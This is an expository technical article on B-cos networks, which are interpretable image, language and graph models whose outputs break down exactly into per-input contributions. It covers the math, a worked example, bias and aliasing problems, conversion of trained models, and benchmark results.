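Like a B-cos network, an ordinary ReLU network can be summarised for a particular photograph by one coefficient for each pixel value. We can leave out the neurons that output zero, and the rest form a chain of weighted sums. Multiplying the weights along the chain gives the coefficients. If the network has no added constants, the pixel values times their coefficients add up exactly to the class score. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, accept this summary as accurate but point out that it means little to a person, because the coefficients mostly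 look like noise when drawn as a picture.

A linear model's weights are hard to read as an explanation partly because they have to cancel out interference as well as pick up the signal. Suppose one sensor measures how yellow a bird's breast is plus the glare of the sun, and a second sensor measures only the glare. The weights $(1, -1)$ recover the yellowness exactly. But the bird affects only the first sensor, so the pattern it produces is $(1, 0)$. Someone who read the weights as evidence would think the second sensor had detected a sign that the bird was not a goldfinch. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) note in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* that the background of a photograph interferes in a similar way. B-cos networks change how each neuron computes its output, so that training makes its weights resemble the pattern that the signal produces.

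### A neuron that measures direction

The dot product of an ordinary neuron depends on the length of its weight vector, the length of the input and the angle between them:

$$w^\top x = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\cos(x, w).$$

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The B-cos transform scales the weight vector to length one, written $\hat w = w/\lVert w\rVert$, and multiplies the dot product by a power of the cosine:

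$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat w^\top x\,\lvert\cos(x, \hat w)\rvert^{B-1}.$$

The designer chooses the exponent $B$, which is at least 1. Since $\hat w^\top x$ is $\lVert x\rVert$ times the cosine, the output has magnitude $\lVert x\rVert\,\lvert\cos(x,\hat w)\rvert^B$ and the sign of the cosine. With $B = 1$, the transform is an ordinary dot product with a unit-length weight vector. The table shows the output as a percentage of $\lVert x\rVert$.

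| Angle between weights and input | $B=1$ | $B=2$ | $B=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 30° | 87 | 75 | 65 |
| 60° | 50 | 25 | 13 |
| 80° | 17 | 3 | 0.5 |

A B-cos neuron's output can never exceed $\lVert x\rVert$, the norm of its input, and reaches that bound only if its weights point in exactly the same direction as the input. For a given input, training can therefore raise the output only by turning the weights towards that input, not by making them larger as it could in an ordinary neuron.

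### Why training turns the weights towards the bird

B-cos classifiers learn with binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats each species as a separate yes-or-no question. A sigmoid turns each logit into a probability $p$, and these probabilities need not sum to one. The loss is $-\ln p$ for the correct species and $-\ln(1-p)$ for each of the others, so it keeps falling as the correct logit rises. Training with softmax would raise the correct logit less directly, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and adding 10 to all of them would leave its output unchanged.

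The bound on each neuron also limits the output of the whole network for a given image. To get close to that limit, the neurons in every layer have to align with their inputs. The goldfinch logit must be large for thousands of different photographs, and a fixed weight vector can't point towards each of them, so training aligns it with patterns that many goldfinches share. The logit must also stay low for other species, so foliage is of little use unless it appears more often with goldfinches than with, for example, warblers.

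Böhle and colleagues illustrate the effect with points in a plane. They kept a cluster of red points in place and arranged the points of the other class in two ways. The best weights for a linear classifier differed greatly between the arrangements, because they describe the boundary between the classes. The best weights for a B-cos unit with a large $B$ pointed at the red cluster both times. The researchers call the explanation similarity-based, since a point counts as red if it lies in the direction of the weight vector.

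Training encourages weights to align with their inputs, but doesn't guarantee alignment for every neuron and input. *B-cos LM* (2025), which applies the transform to language models, measured the cosines between weights and inputs on 100 texts. A larger $B$ generally raised the cosines, but at $B = 2.5$ some weights and inputs aligned very poorly, possibly because some weights had become so specialised that they fit only their own pattern.

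There is also some evidence that alignment improves the explanations. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, built B-cos versions of graph neural networks, which pass information between connected nodes such as the atoms of a molecule. On artificial datasets where they knew which nodes determined the class, the explanations got steadily better at ranking those nodes above the others as $B$ increased. Predictions on real molecules were best at around $B = 2$ and got slightly worse at higher values.

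### Many layers, one matrix

Let $a$ be the input to a layer and $\hat W$ the matrix whose rows are the layer's weight vectors, each of length one. The layer's output is

$$\widetilde W(a)\,a, \qquad\text{where}\qquad \widetilde W(a) = \lvert\cos(a, \hat W)\rvert^{B-1} \odot \hat W.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means here that each row of $\hat W$ is multiplied by the cosine factor of its own neuron. These factors depend on the input, but once the input is known they are just numbers. With $L$ layers, where $a_1 = x$ is the image and each layer's output is the next layer's input, substitution gives

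$$f(x) = \widetilde W_L(a_L)\cdots\widetilde W_2(a_2)\,\widetilde W_1(a_1)\,x = W(x)\,x.$$

The product of all the matrices is a single matrix $W(x)$ with one row per class and one column per input value. The contribution of input $i$ to class $c$ is

$$s_{c,i}(x) = W(x)_{c,i}\,x_i,$$

and adding these over all $i$ gives the logit $f_c(x)$ exactly. To draw a map, one adds up the contributions of each pixel's colour channels. Software doesn't have to build the whole matrix. One backward pass through the network, with the cosine factors held constant, gives the row for one class. Stopping the product at an earlier layer explains a neuron inside the network in the same way.

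The coefficients of a B-cos neuron always lie along its learned vector $\hat w$, and the input changes only their size. The matrix $W(x)$ is therefore a product of weights that the network learned and used, so two networks that compute the same score in different ways will generally have different maps. By contrast, the coefficients $f(x)\,x/\lVert x\rVert^2$ reproduce the score of any model but are only a rescaled copy of the image.

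A ReLU network without constants also has an exact sum, so this property does not set B-cos apart. Groß and colleagues say that the weights of such a network lack the meaning that alignment gives to B-cos weights. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, partly disagree. They argue that ordinary pretrained networks already contain meaningful alignment, but that the abrupt switching of ReLU neurons hides it. When computing the coefficients, they partly count neurons just below zero, without changing the prediction. On ResNet-50, a standard image network, this reduced infidelity from 83 to 6. Infidelity measures how badly an explanation predicts the network's response to altered inputs.

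This weakens the claim that readable coefficients require a special architecture. But the softened coefficients are no longer those the network applied, so their contributions generally don't add up to the score. A B-cos network provides both readable coefficients and contributions that add up exactly to the score, but it requires training a new model or converting an existing one.

### A worked example with two inputs

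Take a network with $B = 2$, two inputs, two neurons in the first layer and one in the second. The input is $x = (3, 4)$, which has length 5.

| Neuron | Weights | Dot product | Cosine | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, top | (1, 0) | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| First layer, bottom | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Second layer | (0, 1) | 5 | 0.9409 | 4.70 |

The bottom neuron's weight vector points in the same direction as the input, so the neuron outputs the maximum of 5. The second layer receives $(1.8, 5)$, a vector of length 5.314, so the cosine between its weights and this input is $5/5.314 \approx 0.9409$.

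Multiplying each row of weights by its cosine gives the two matrices, and their product is

$$W(x) = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.9409\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0\\ 0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.5645 & 0.7527\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first input contributes $3 \times 0.5645 \approx 1.69$ and the second $4 \times 0.7527 \approx 3.01$. Together they make 4.70, the network's output.

The top neuron has a weight of zero in the second layer, yet it affects the result. Its output of 1.8 turns the second layer's input slightly away from $(0, 1)$, which lowers the final output from 5 to 4.70. In the explanation, this reduction appears only in the factor 0.9409, which shrinks both contributions by the same proportion, and not as a separate negative contribution.

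### What the contributions do not predict

Setting the first input to zero lowers the output by about 2.14, more than the 1.69 that input contributed, because the cosines also change. For the input $(0, 4)$, the bottom neuron has a dot product of 3.2 and its cosine falls to 0.8, so it outputs 2.56. The top neuron outputs zero, which raises the second layer's cosine to 1, so the final output is also 2.56.

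Setting the second input to zero instead lowers the output by 4.34, to 0.37, although that input's contribution was 3.01. The two drops add up to 6.48, more than the whole output. The explanation is complete for the input $(3, 4)$, but it doesn't predict how changing that input would affect the output.

Satkiewicz and colleagues explain that $W(x)$ is the matrix the network applies to the current input, while the gradient also accounts for how that matrix changes with the input. The two agree at almost every input in a ReLU network, but they can differ in a B-cos network because even a small change in the input alters the cosines. At $(3, 4)$, the gradient of the example is about $(0.334, 0.925)$ and the coefficients are $(0.565, 0.753)$, so the coefficients overstate how strongly the output responds to a small change in the first input.

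The gradient times the input gives 1.00 and 3.70, which also add up to 4.70, because doubling both inputs of this network doubles its output. Completeness alone therefore can't determine how much credit each input deserves. The B-cos contributions arguably better describe what the network did with this input, while the gradient describes how the output responds to a small change in the input. SENN's stability penalty pushes these two sets of numbers closer together, but B-cos training has no such penalty.

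If a B-cos explanation credits a garden feeder in a birdwatcher's photograph with 2 points of the "goldfinch" score, the feeder did supply those 2 points under the weights the network used for that photograph. Finding out whether the network would still recognise the bird without the feeder requires altering the photograph and running the network again.

### Colours and activation functions

A B-cos image model receives six numbers per pixel instead of three: $[r, g, b, 1-r, 1-g, 1-b]$, with each colour between 0 and 1. In the usual encoding, a black pixel is $(0, 0, 0)$ and contributes nothing, whatever its weights are. Training for large outputs would then favour bright regions, and a goldfinch's black cap could never count directly as evidence. With six channels, every pixel's values sum to 3.

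The extra channels also allow the coefficients to be shown in colour. B-cos training aligns the direction of the weights with the input but not their length, so a colour has to be identifiable from its direction alone. Six channels give each colour its own direction, whereas with three channels the almost black pixel $(0.001, 0, 0)$ points the same way as pure red, $(1, 0, 0)$.

Böhle and colleagues can therefore turn a row of $W(x)$ back into a colour picture, which often looks like the object. These pictures include only pixels with a positive total contribution, so they leave out evidence against the class. Fully explaining a logit requires a contribution map that shows both positive and negative contributions.

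A B-cos network with $B > 1$ needs no ReLU, because the cosine factor already makes it nonlinear. But the first version used MaxOut, which gives each neuron two weight vectors and passes on the larger output. For a given image, only the vector with the larger output enters $W(x)$, so the sum stays exact. A large output still requires one of the two vectors to align well with the neuron's input. In the experiments, networks with MaxOut were much easier to train than those with ReLU, where a neuron can get stuck at zero.

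### Attention and position

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and let the patches exchange information through attention. If $x_j$ is the vector for patch $j$, attention computes for patch $i$

$$\sum_j A_{ij}(X)\,V x_j,$$

where $V$ is a fixed matrix and the attention weights $A_{ij}(X)$ depend on all the patches. This is again a sum of inputs with input-dependent coefficients, so it fits into $W(x)$ without modification. Böhle and colleagues got the best results by leaving the calculations inside the attention step linear and using the B-cos transform only for the projection that follows. The resulting map covers the attention weights together with all the other layers, whereas a plot of attention weights alone ignores the rest of the network.

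The map still treats the attention weights as given. Suppose a patch showing the bill makes the network attend strongly to the breast. The map then credits the breast for the information it passed on, but doesn't credit the bill for directing attention there. The worked example had the same limitation with cosines.

Positional information causes a different problem. Attention alone ignores where a patch came from, so transformers usually add a learned vector $e_j$, called a positional embedding, to each patch $x_j$. The layers then process $x_j + e_j$, and part of the class score comes from the embeddings. A map of the pixels leaves that part out, so the explanations of B-cos vision transformers are incomplete. Böhle and colleagues found no harm to interpretability in their experiments, and they leave designing a transformer without such additions to future work. The graph networks by Groß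 and colleagues have a similar gap. When these networks add information about chemical bonds to the atoms' values, the bonds receive no contributions of their own.

### Constants that decide between two classes

If the neurons keep their added constants, known as biases, the output has the form

$$f(x) = W(x)\,x + b(x),$$

where $b(x)$ collects everything that the constants add to each logit by the time they reach the last layer. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025), which extends the design to image generators, gives the reason for removing them: only without $b(x)$ does $W(x)$ capture the whole computation.

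Suppose the pixels contribute 3.0 to "goldfinch" and 3.2 to "yellow warbler", while the constants add 1.4 and 0.4. The network predicts "goldfinch" by 4.4 to 3.6, but the maps suggest that the warbler had more evidence. (These numbers are invented.)

Böhle and colleagues tested how often this matters by leaving the biases in several small B-cos networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each test image, they calculated how much of the gap between the logits of the two most likely classes came from $b(x)$. This share depended on the type of normalisation layer, which rescales a network's internal values to make training easier. With batch and instance normalisation, two common types, the biases accounted for most of the gap. With layer normalisation they were not decisive, and with a fourth type they even seemed to favour the runner-up. A pixel map could therefore miss the main reason one class scored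 higher than another.

Removing the biases from ordinary layers is simple, but normalisation layers need more care. They compute

$$\gamma\,\frac{a - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}} + \beta.$$

The learned constant $\beta$ must be removed. Dividing by the standard deviation can stay, because it is one more factor in $W(x)$, like the cosines. Subtracting the mean is also harmless if the layer calculates it from the current image. For the values 2, 4 and 6, subtracting their mean from the first gives $\tfrac23\times2 - \tfrac13\times4 - \tfrac13\times6 = -2$, which is still a weighted sum of the inputs. Once the network is trained, however, batch normalisation normally subtracts an average stored during training. That average doesn't depend on the current image, so it acts as a constant, and bias-free batch normalisation leaves out the subtraction too.

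### Image edges as a substitute

Böhle and colleagues found that some B-cos networks without bias terms learned to use the edge of the picture as a substitute. Every image has an edge, so it could serve as the missing constant. The edge made large positive contributions to all classes, and the object then lowered the scores of the wrong classes. As a result, the networks' maps highlighted the edge in every photograph.

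These maps were faithful, because the score did come from the edge of the image, but they were hard to understand. A birdwatcher would see that the top border of the photograph raised the score for "goldfinch", but not that it raised the scores for a thousand other classes equally. Subtracting the average map over all classes removed the edge and made the object visible again.

Böhle and colleagues suspect that the training loss caused this. They had already tried to encourage positive evidence by adding a fixed number, $\ln(1/(C-1))$ for $C$ classes, to every logit before the sigmoid. This number is about −6.9 for the thousand classes of ImageNet, and because it is the same for every class, it doesn't affect their ranking. A network that outputs zero then assigns each class a probability of $1/C$, and the correct class needs a large positive output to reach a high probability. But binary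 cross-entropy still rewarded negative evidence. The target for each wrong class is 0, so the loss keeps falling as that class's logit becomes more negative, and the network can lower its loss by treating the bird as evidence against the 999 other classes.

With the target for the wrong classes raised from 0 to $1/C$, the loss for a wrong class is lowest when its probability is exactly $1/C$, which happens when the network's output for it is zero. Pushing the output below zero then raises the loss. Networks trained in this way concentrated their positive contributions on the object. The architecture guaranteed an exact sum with either target, but the maps were readable only with the new one, so an explanation built into the architecture can be exact and still be hard to read.

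### CoDA networks, the predecessor

The same group had combined exact sums with alignment a year before the first B-cos paper. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, introduced CoDA networks, whose units compute a new weight vector for each input:

$$w(x) = g(Mx + b), \qquad \text{output} = w(x)^\top x.$$

The function $g$ limits the length of $w(x)$ to one, so the output can't exceed $\lVert x\rVert$. The constant $b$ is harmless here because it affects the output only through the weights. Layers of such units collapse into one matrix, just as B-cos layers do. The six colour channels also come from this paper.

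A unit that computes its own weights could copy its input. If $M$ were the identity matrix and $b$ zero, $w(x)$ would be the input scaled to length one, and every image would produce the maximum output. CoDA networks prevent this by giving $M$ a low rank, so it can represent only a few independent patterns. In one demonstration, a unit limited to three patterns was trained to produce large outputs for thousands of noisy copies of three handwritten digits. As a result, $M$ encoded the three digits without the noise.

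CoDA networks made predictions as fast as ordinary networks but took much longer to train, and the first paper had no results for the full ImageNet dataset. *Optimising for Interpretability* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2021) describes a later version that placed CoDA layers on top of a conventional network. This made ImageNet manageable, but the contributions came from the conventional network's intermediate layers instead of from pixels.

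*Towards Designing Inherently Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Böhle's doctoral thesis (2024), describes CoDA as a proof of concept and B-cos networks as a distillation of its most relevant aspects. A B-cos neuron has one fixed weight vector, and the input changes only that vector's scale, so B-cos neurons can replace the neurons in existing architectures. Calculating the lengths and cosines requires extra computation, and the first implementation took up to 60% longer than an ordinary network of the same size.

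### Where and what, but no name

For the goldfinch in the shadow, a concept bottleneck model gave "black cap" a score of 0.2 and multiplied it by a weight of 4. A B-cos network might instead show a dark patch above a yellow one, with the number of points those pixels contributed to "goldfinch". The user sees where the evidence is and roughly what pattern the network responded to. But the user can't tell from the map whether the cap's colour, its outline or its contrast with the yellow feathers mattered, and the map doesn't name any of these features.

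The B-cos explanation starts at the pixels and needs no concept labels. It can also compare two classes. Subtracting the map for "yellow warbler" from the map for "goldfinch" gives a map that adds up to the difference between the two classes' logits. This partly answers Rudin's complaint that the heatmaps for a husky and a flute looked alike, because the difference between two similar B-cos maps still shows which pixels favoured one class over the other.

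People can name the neurons in a B-cos network after it is trained. Böhle and colleagues studied neurons in the middle of the network by looking at the images that activated each one most strongly, along with the matching parts of $W(x)$. They labelled one neuron "wheels", another "faces" and another "eyes", and checked a hundred images for each. Several neurons responded to watermarks, which can help a classifier if they appear mainly in photographs of certain classes. A bottleneck model with a fixed list of bird concepts would have no entry for watermarks, although they could still influence its scores.

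These names play no part in the prediction, so users can't correct a prediction by changing them, as they can in a bottleneck model. It is also uncertain whether the maps are useful to people. Böhle argues that they suit human readers because they show where the relevant parts of the image are and resemble those parts, but acknowledges that the thesis did not test this with people.

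## How accurate are B-cos networks, and can existing models be converted?

On ImageNet, B-cos versions of most convolutional networks were at most about two percentage points less accurate than the originals. Small transformers and some newer designs lost more. At first, researchers had to train every B-cos network from scratch. Since 2024 they have also been able to convert existing trained networks, which takes less time and often gives better accuracy.

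### What a higher exponent costs

Böhle and colleagues measured how the exponent $B$, which penalises poor alignment between weights and input, affects accuracy on CIFAR-10. They used a simple network of nine convolutional layers with MaxOut.

| Exponent $B$ | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5% |
| 1.25 | 93.8% |
| 1.5 | 93.7% |
| 1.75 | 93.7% |
| 2 | 93.2% |
| 2.25 | 92.6% |
| 2.5 | 92.4% |

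Accuracy peaked at 93.8% with $B = 1.25$ and fell to 92.4% with $B = 2.5$. The network with $B = 2$ was about as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-56, which reached 93.0% on the same data. Without MaxOut, the $B = 2$ network reached 91.5%.

The explanations improved as $B$ rose. The coefficients for "horse" or "car", when drawn as a picture, looked more and more like the object in the photograph, and the contribution maps scored much higher on a localisation test.

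### The grid pointing game

The localisation test is called the grid pointing game. The researchers arrange nine images of different classes in a three-by-three mosaic and give the whole mosaic to the network. For each of the nine classes, they calculate how much of the positive contribution lies in the right cell:

$$\text{score}_c = \frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{cell }c}\max(s_{c,i},\,0)}{\sum_i \max(s_{c,i},\,0)}.$$

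If the map for "goldfinch" has 9 points of positive contributions in the goldfinch's cell and 1 point in total in the other eight cells, the score is 90%. A map that spreads its contributions evenly across all nine cells scores 11%. The published figures are averages over 500 mosaics. Nobody has to outline the objects by hand, because the researchers know where they put each image.

The test is good at detecting maps that look the same for every class, the problem Rudin raised with the husky and the flute. Attention rollout, a common way of summarising a transformer's attention weights, produces such maps, and on average it scores no better than a map that spreads attribution evenly.

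But a high score does not show that a map is faithful. A program that found the goldfinch with a different classifier and coloured in its cell would score 100%, whatever the tested network had computed. A faithful map can also lose points. If a yellow flower in a neighbouring image raises the goldfinch logit, the map should show it, but the test counts it as an error. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge this problem. When they kept only the 11,300 or so strongest pixels of each map, about 2.5% of the mosaic, the scores went up, even though the trimmed maps no longer added up to the logit.

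Mosaics are also unusual inputs. The test assumes that the network processes each small image much as it would on its own, and the researchers used only images that the network had classified correctly and with high confidence. The assumption is doubtful for transformers, because their attention mixes information from the whole mosaic. The researchers therefore applied the transformers to overlapping windows and used mosaics of four images, where an explanation spread evenly over the mosaic scores 25%.

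### Results on ImageNet

The 2022 paper converted four standard network designs and trained them from scratch, without batch normalisation, ReLU or max pooling. The converted VGG-11 was 0.6 points more accurate than the ordinary version, while the other three were 1.1 to 1.9 points less accurate. One of them, DenseNet-121, caught up when trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 100.

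The 2024 version brought back normalisation layers, without their biases, and covered many more designs. The table shows accuracy and localisation in percent. ViT-Ti and ViT-L are the smallest and largest vision transformers in the study, and ViT$_C$-L is a large transformer that begins with four convolutional layers. The last two columns give scores for Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method.

| Network | Accuracy | Difference from ordinary version | B-cos map | Integrated Gradients, same network | Integrated Gradients, ordinary network |
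|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 | −0.2 | 90.2 | 57.5 | 26.9 |
| ResNet-152, long training | 80.2 | −2.1 | 85.3 | 41.1 | 29.8 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, long training | 77.5 | −5.0 | 69.6 | 31.9 | 23.1 |
| ViT-Ti | 60.0 | −10.3 | 69.8 | 57.6 | 39.8 |
| ViT-L | 75.1 | −0.7 | 74.0 | 56.3 | 41.8 |
| ViT$_C$-L | 77.8 | −0.1 | 87.3 | 57.4 | 42.0 |

Eleven B-cos convolutional networks trained on a standard 90-epoch schedule were 0.2 to 2.0 points less accurate than their ordinary counterparts. Training for 600 epochs with more varied images raised the B-cos ResNet-50 to 79.5%, but the ordinary version gained more, so the gap widened to 1.4 points. The B-cos version's localisation score also fell from 90.2% to 86.2%. ConvNeXt-Tiny lost the most accuracy among the convolutional networks. Böhle and colleagues point out that other researchers had carefully tuned the long schedule for the ordinary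 ConvNeXt, and they expect similar tuning to help the B-cos version, which is plausible, though they did not test it.

Some of the loss in accuracy probably comes from removing the biases. When the researchers also trained the eleven ordinary networks without biases, nine of the B-cos networks were more accurate than their counterparts. Someone choosing between the two designs would still compare the B-cos network with an ordinary one that has its biases.

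Small transformers lost a lot of accuracy, while large ones lost almost none. The four convolutional layers at the start improved accuracy and localisation, and made the maps more stable when the image shifted by a few pixels.

Integrated Gradients did worse than the B-cos maps on every network, but it did much better on B-cos networks than on ordinary ones, even though it was not designed for them. For ResNet-50, it scored 57.5% on the B-cos version and 26.9% on the ordinary one. Grad-CAM was a stronger competitor to the B-cos maps, although it explains only a fraction of the network and its maps are much coarser.

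B-cos layers also take more computing time. In the first implementation, the overhead was up to 60% for both training and prediction, though Böhle and colleagues expected better code to reduce it significantly.

### Converting a trained network

Training a large model from scratch can cost millions of dollars, so few people would retrain one just to get better explanations. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) showed in *B-cosification* that retraining from scratch is often unnecessary. An ordinary ReLU network is already very close to a B-cos network with $B = 1$ and added biases. Their method first rewrites the network in that form, which leaves its predictions unchanged, and then alters $B$ and the biases.

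The rewriting begins with the colours. B-cos networks take six colour channels, while ordinary networks take three and normalise each one by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. After this normalisation, the inverted channel $1-r$ has exactly the opposite value of $r$. The method therefore splits each first-layer weight $w$ into $w/2$ for the colour and $-w/2$ for its inverse. With a weight of 0.8 and a normalised red value of 1.5, the two channels together give

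$$0.4 \times 1.5 + (-0.4)\times(-1.5) = 1.2 = 0.8 \times 1.5.$$

The ReLU steps can stay, because ReLU is the same as MaxOut with a second weight vector of zeros. The weight vectors also keep their original lengths, since scaling them all to length one would disrupt what the network has learned. Training could then raise a neuron's output by lengthening its weight vector instead of aligning it with the input. A batch normalisation layer cancels the effect of the extra length, and one usually follows in convolutional networks.

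At this point the maps are still hard to read, because nothing in the original training encouraged alignment. The method then sets $B$ to 2, deletes all biases and trains the network further on its original task. Arya and colleagues tried several ways of doing this with ResNet-18.

| ResNet-18 | Accuracy (%) | Localisation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 69.6 | 21.4 |
| B-cos network trained from scratch | 68.5 | 87.4 |
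| Converted, $B = 1$ | 70.6 | 33.9 |
| Converted, $B = 1.5$ | 71.6 | 84.3 |
| Converted, $B = 2$ from the start | 71.5 | 87.6 |
| Converted, $B$ rising to 2 over 90 epochs | 70.2 | 88.8 |
| Converted, $B$ learned during training | 71.8 | 89.4 |
| Converted, $B = 2$, biases kept | 71.2 | 47.2 |

Making both changes at once worked about as well as the gradual alternatives, so this simpler method was used for the other networks. Most of the improvement in localisation came between $B = 1$ and $B = 1.5$.

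Keeping the biases nearly halved ResNet-18's localisation score but made almost no difference in one version of ResNet-50 (92.6% with biases and 92.7% without). The maps of a network with biases leave out whatever the biases contribute, and the pointing game can't detect that omission. Accuracy can also be a poor guide to the quality of the maps. When a converted ResNet-18 kept the step in which batch normalisation subtracts a stored average, its accuracy fell by only half a point, but its localisation score dropped from 86.8% to 28.8%.

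### How much training conversion saves

The next table shows ImageNet accuracy for five of the twelve networks in the study. The last column shows how many epochs the converted network took to match the B-cos network trained from scratch for 90 epochs.

| Network | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | Converted | Epochs to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.5 | 46 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 76.3 | 18 |
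| ViT-Ti | 70.3 | 60.0 | 69.3 | 10 |
| ViT-L | 75.8 | 75.1 | 75.5 | 66 |
| ViT$_C$-L | 77.9 | 77.8 | 77.1 | never |

On average, the converted networks were 2.5 points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch and reached their accuracy 5.2 times faster. This speedup doesn't count the training of the original network, which someone else has usually done already. The smallest transformer benefited most, with its accuracy shortfall against the ordinary version shrinking from 10.3 points to 1.0. The two largest transformers with convolutional layers remained less accurate than the versions trained from scratch.

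Five of the twelve converted networks were more accurate than the ordinary networks they came from, probably mostly because of the extra training. When the ordinary networks also trained for another 90 epochs, only two converted networks were more accurate, and the other ten were 0.2 to 2.8 points less accurate.

The extra training can also lower accuracy. A stronger ResNet-50, trained with a longer and more elaborate schedule, fell from 80.9% to 77.3% when converted. The same network fell to 77.7% when given the extra training without conversion, so the B-cos layers account for only a small part of the drop. Converting a highly tuned network would probably require an equally well-tuned training schedule.

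The largest networks in these experiments, ViT-L and ViT$_C$-L, had roughly 300 million adjustable weights each. Current language models are much larger, so it is uncertain how well conversion works for the models that are most expensive to retrain.

### A converted CLIP

Arya and colleagues also converted a small version of CLIP whose image encoder is a ResNet-50. They left the text encoder unchanged and trained the converted image encoder to produce the same embeddings as the original. This required only images, which they took from either ImageNet or CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned pictures from the web.

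The original encoder classified 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly without training on ImageNet labels. The converted one reached 59% after learning from ImageNet images and 52% after learning from CC3M. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed at 71% with either collection. The losses were larger on specialised tasks. Accuracy fell from 54% to 37% on car models with ImageNet images and to 35% with CC3M, and from 58% to 38% on handwritten digits with both. The paper calls the converted model competitive, which is fair for everyday photographs but less so for these specialised tasks.

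A user of the converted CLIP can enter any text, such as "a photo of a cow", and get a map of the pixels that made the image match it. The first maps were widely scattered, but they became much sharper when the researchers gave more weight to the image positions whose vectors best matched the text, and sharpest when they explained only the single best position. These sharper maps can show where the cow is, but they don't fully account for CLIP's classification, because they explain a different number from the similarity that CLIP uses to classify the whole image.

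### Language models

*B-cos LM* applies the conversion to BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, language models usually fine-tuned for one task, such as sorting texts into categories. The researchers deleted the biases, set $B$ to 1.5 and removed the activation functions from the part that makes the final prediction. Because these models need fine-tuning anyway, they adapted to the new layers and learned the task in the same training run. The explanation divides the class score among the tokens (words or parts of words).

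The converted BERT was about one percentage point less accurate than ordinary BERT in tests on news topics and hate speech, and 4.2 points less accurate on film reviews.

Two of the tests of faithfulness hid parts of the text and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. One hid the highest-ranked tokens. The other kept only those tokens, so a faithful explanation should cause little or no drop. The researchers repeated both tests with shares of the text from 10% to 90%. On hate speech, hiding the tokens that the B-cos explanation ranked highest lowered the probability by an average of 60 points. For the best post-hoc method, the drop was 45 points, both on the same B-cos model and on an ordinary BERT. The comparison on the same model is more informative, because two models may react differently to missing words.

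A third test adapts the grid pointing game to text by joining passages from different classes into one sequence. The B-cos explanations scored highest on news and hate speech. On film reviews they scored 70.3%, slightly below the 71.3% for Shapley value sampling, a post-hoc method, applied to ordinary BERT. This was the only one of the nine comparisons in which another method did better, so the paper's statement that B-cos explanations are consistently more faithful is nearly right. The researchers also report that people found the B-cos explanations easier to interpret than post-hoc ones.

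### Molecules and other graphs

In May 2026, Groß and colleagues compared their B-cos graph networks, trained from scratch rather than converted, with ordinary ones of the same depth and width. They reported F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. The B-cos networks scored 0.72, compared with 0.80 for the ordinary ones, at predicting which compounds act against lung cancer cells, and 0.73 compared with 0.79 at predicting which ones inhibit HIV. The two designs tied at recognising patterns in artificial graphs. On handwritten digits represented as graphs of small image regions, the B-cos network did better, scoring 0.93 compared with 0.86 to 0.90 for the ordinary network.

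The researchers tested the explanations on three datasets where the parts of the input that determine the class are known. In one, each molecule contains a benzene ring with two halogen atoms, and the class depends on which halogen it is and where the two atoms sit on the ring. The relevant atoms are therefore the six in the ring and the two halogens. The researchers compared these with the eight atoms that had the largest contributions, dividing the number of atoms in both sets by the number in at least one. The B-cos explanations averaged 0.96 on this measure, and Integrated Gradients on an ordinary network averaged 0.83. On the digits, the scores were 0.91 and 0.63.

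B-cos explanations took about one millisecond per graph, compared with 60 to 80 milliseconds for Integrated Gradients and around 300 for GNNExplainer, a post-hoc method that searches for the most important part of each graph.

Groß and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons measure plausibility, meaning agreement with the known answer, and not faithfulness. For the digits, the known answer is every region that contains some ink, but a network could sensibly use an empty region to tell a 3 from an 8. A faithful explanation would then include that region and lose points.

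### Chest X-rays and the grid in the maps

Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, found that a grid pattern covered the explanation maps for medical images and made them unsuitable for clinical use. The pattern is less obvious with photographs. Böhle and colleagues had already seen it in their ResNets and suspected that it came from the steps in which the network shrinks the image.

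Many convolutional networks shrink an image by keeping only every second value in each direction. If neighbouring values alternate between bright and dark, the smaller image is either all bright or all dark, depending on where the sampling starts. This effect, where a fine pattern turns into a false coarse one, is called aliasing. In a B-cos network, aliasing distorts the dot products and the cosines, and therefore the matrix $W(x)$ and the map. The resulting grid in the map faithfully reflects the network's computation, but a doctor can't learn anything about the lungs from it.

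The solution is to remove patterns too fine for the smaller image before dropping any values. Arya and colleagues tried two filters for this. BlurPool averages neighbouring values. ASAP splits the image into patterns of different fineness, deletes those the smaller image can't represent and recombines the rest. Both filters are part of the network, so the explanation still describes the real computation, unlike a map that is blurred after it is finished.

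The table shows the results for detecting pneumonia with a ResNet-50, in percent. Recall is the share of pneumonia cases that the network found. The last two columns compare the maps with boxes that mark the affected areas.

| Network | Accuracy | Recall | Positive contributions inside the boxes | Overlap with the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.5 | 50.6 | – | – |
| B-cos | 80.5 | 74.8 | 24.1 | 4.7 |
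| B-cos with BlurPool | 79.2 | 79.2 | 20.1 | 10.6 |
| B-cos with ASAP | 79.9 | 77.5 | 21.1 | 9.6 |

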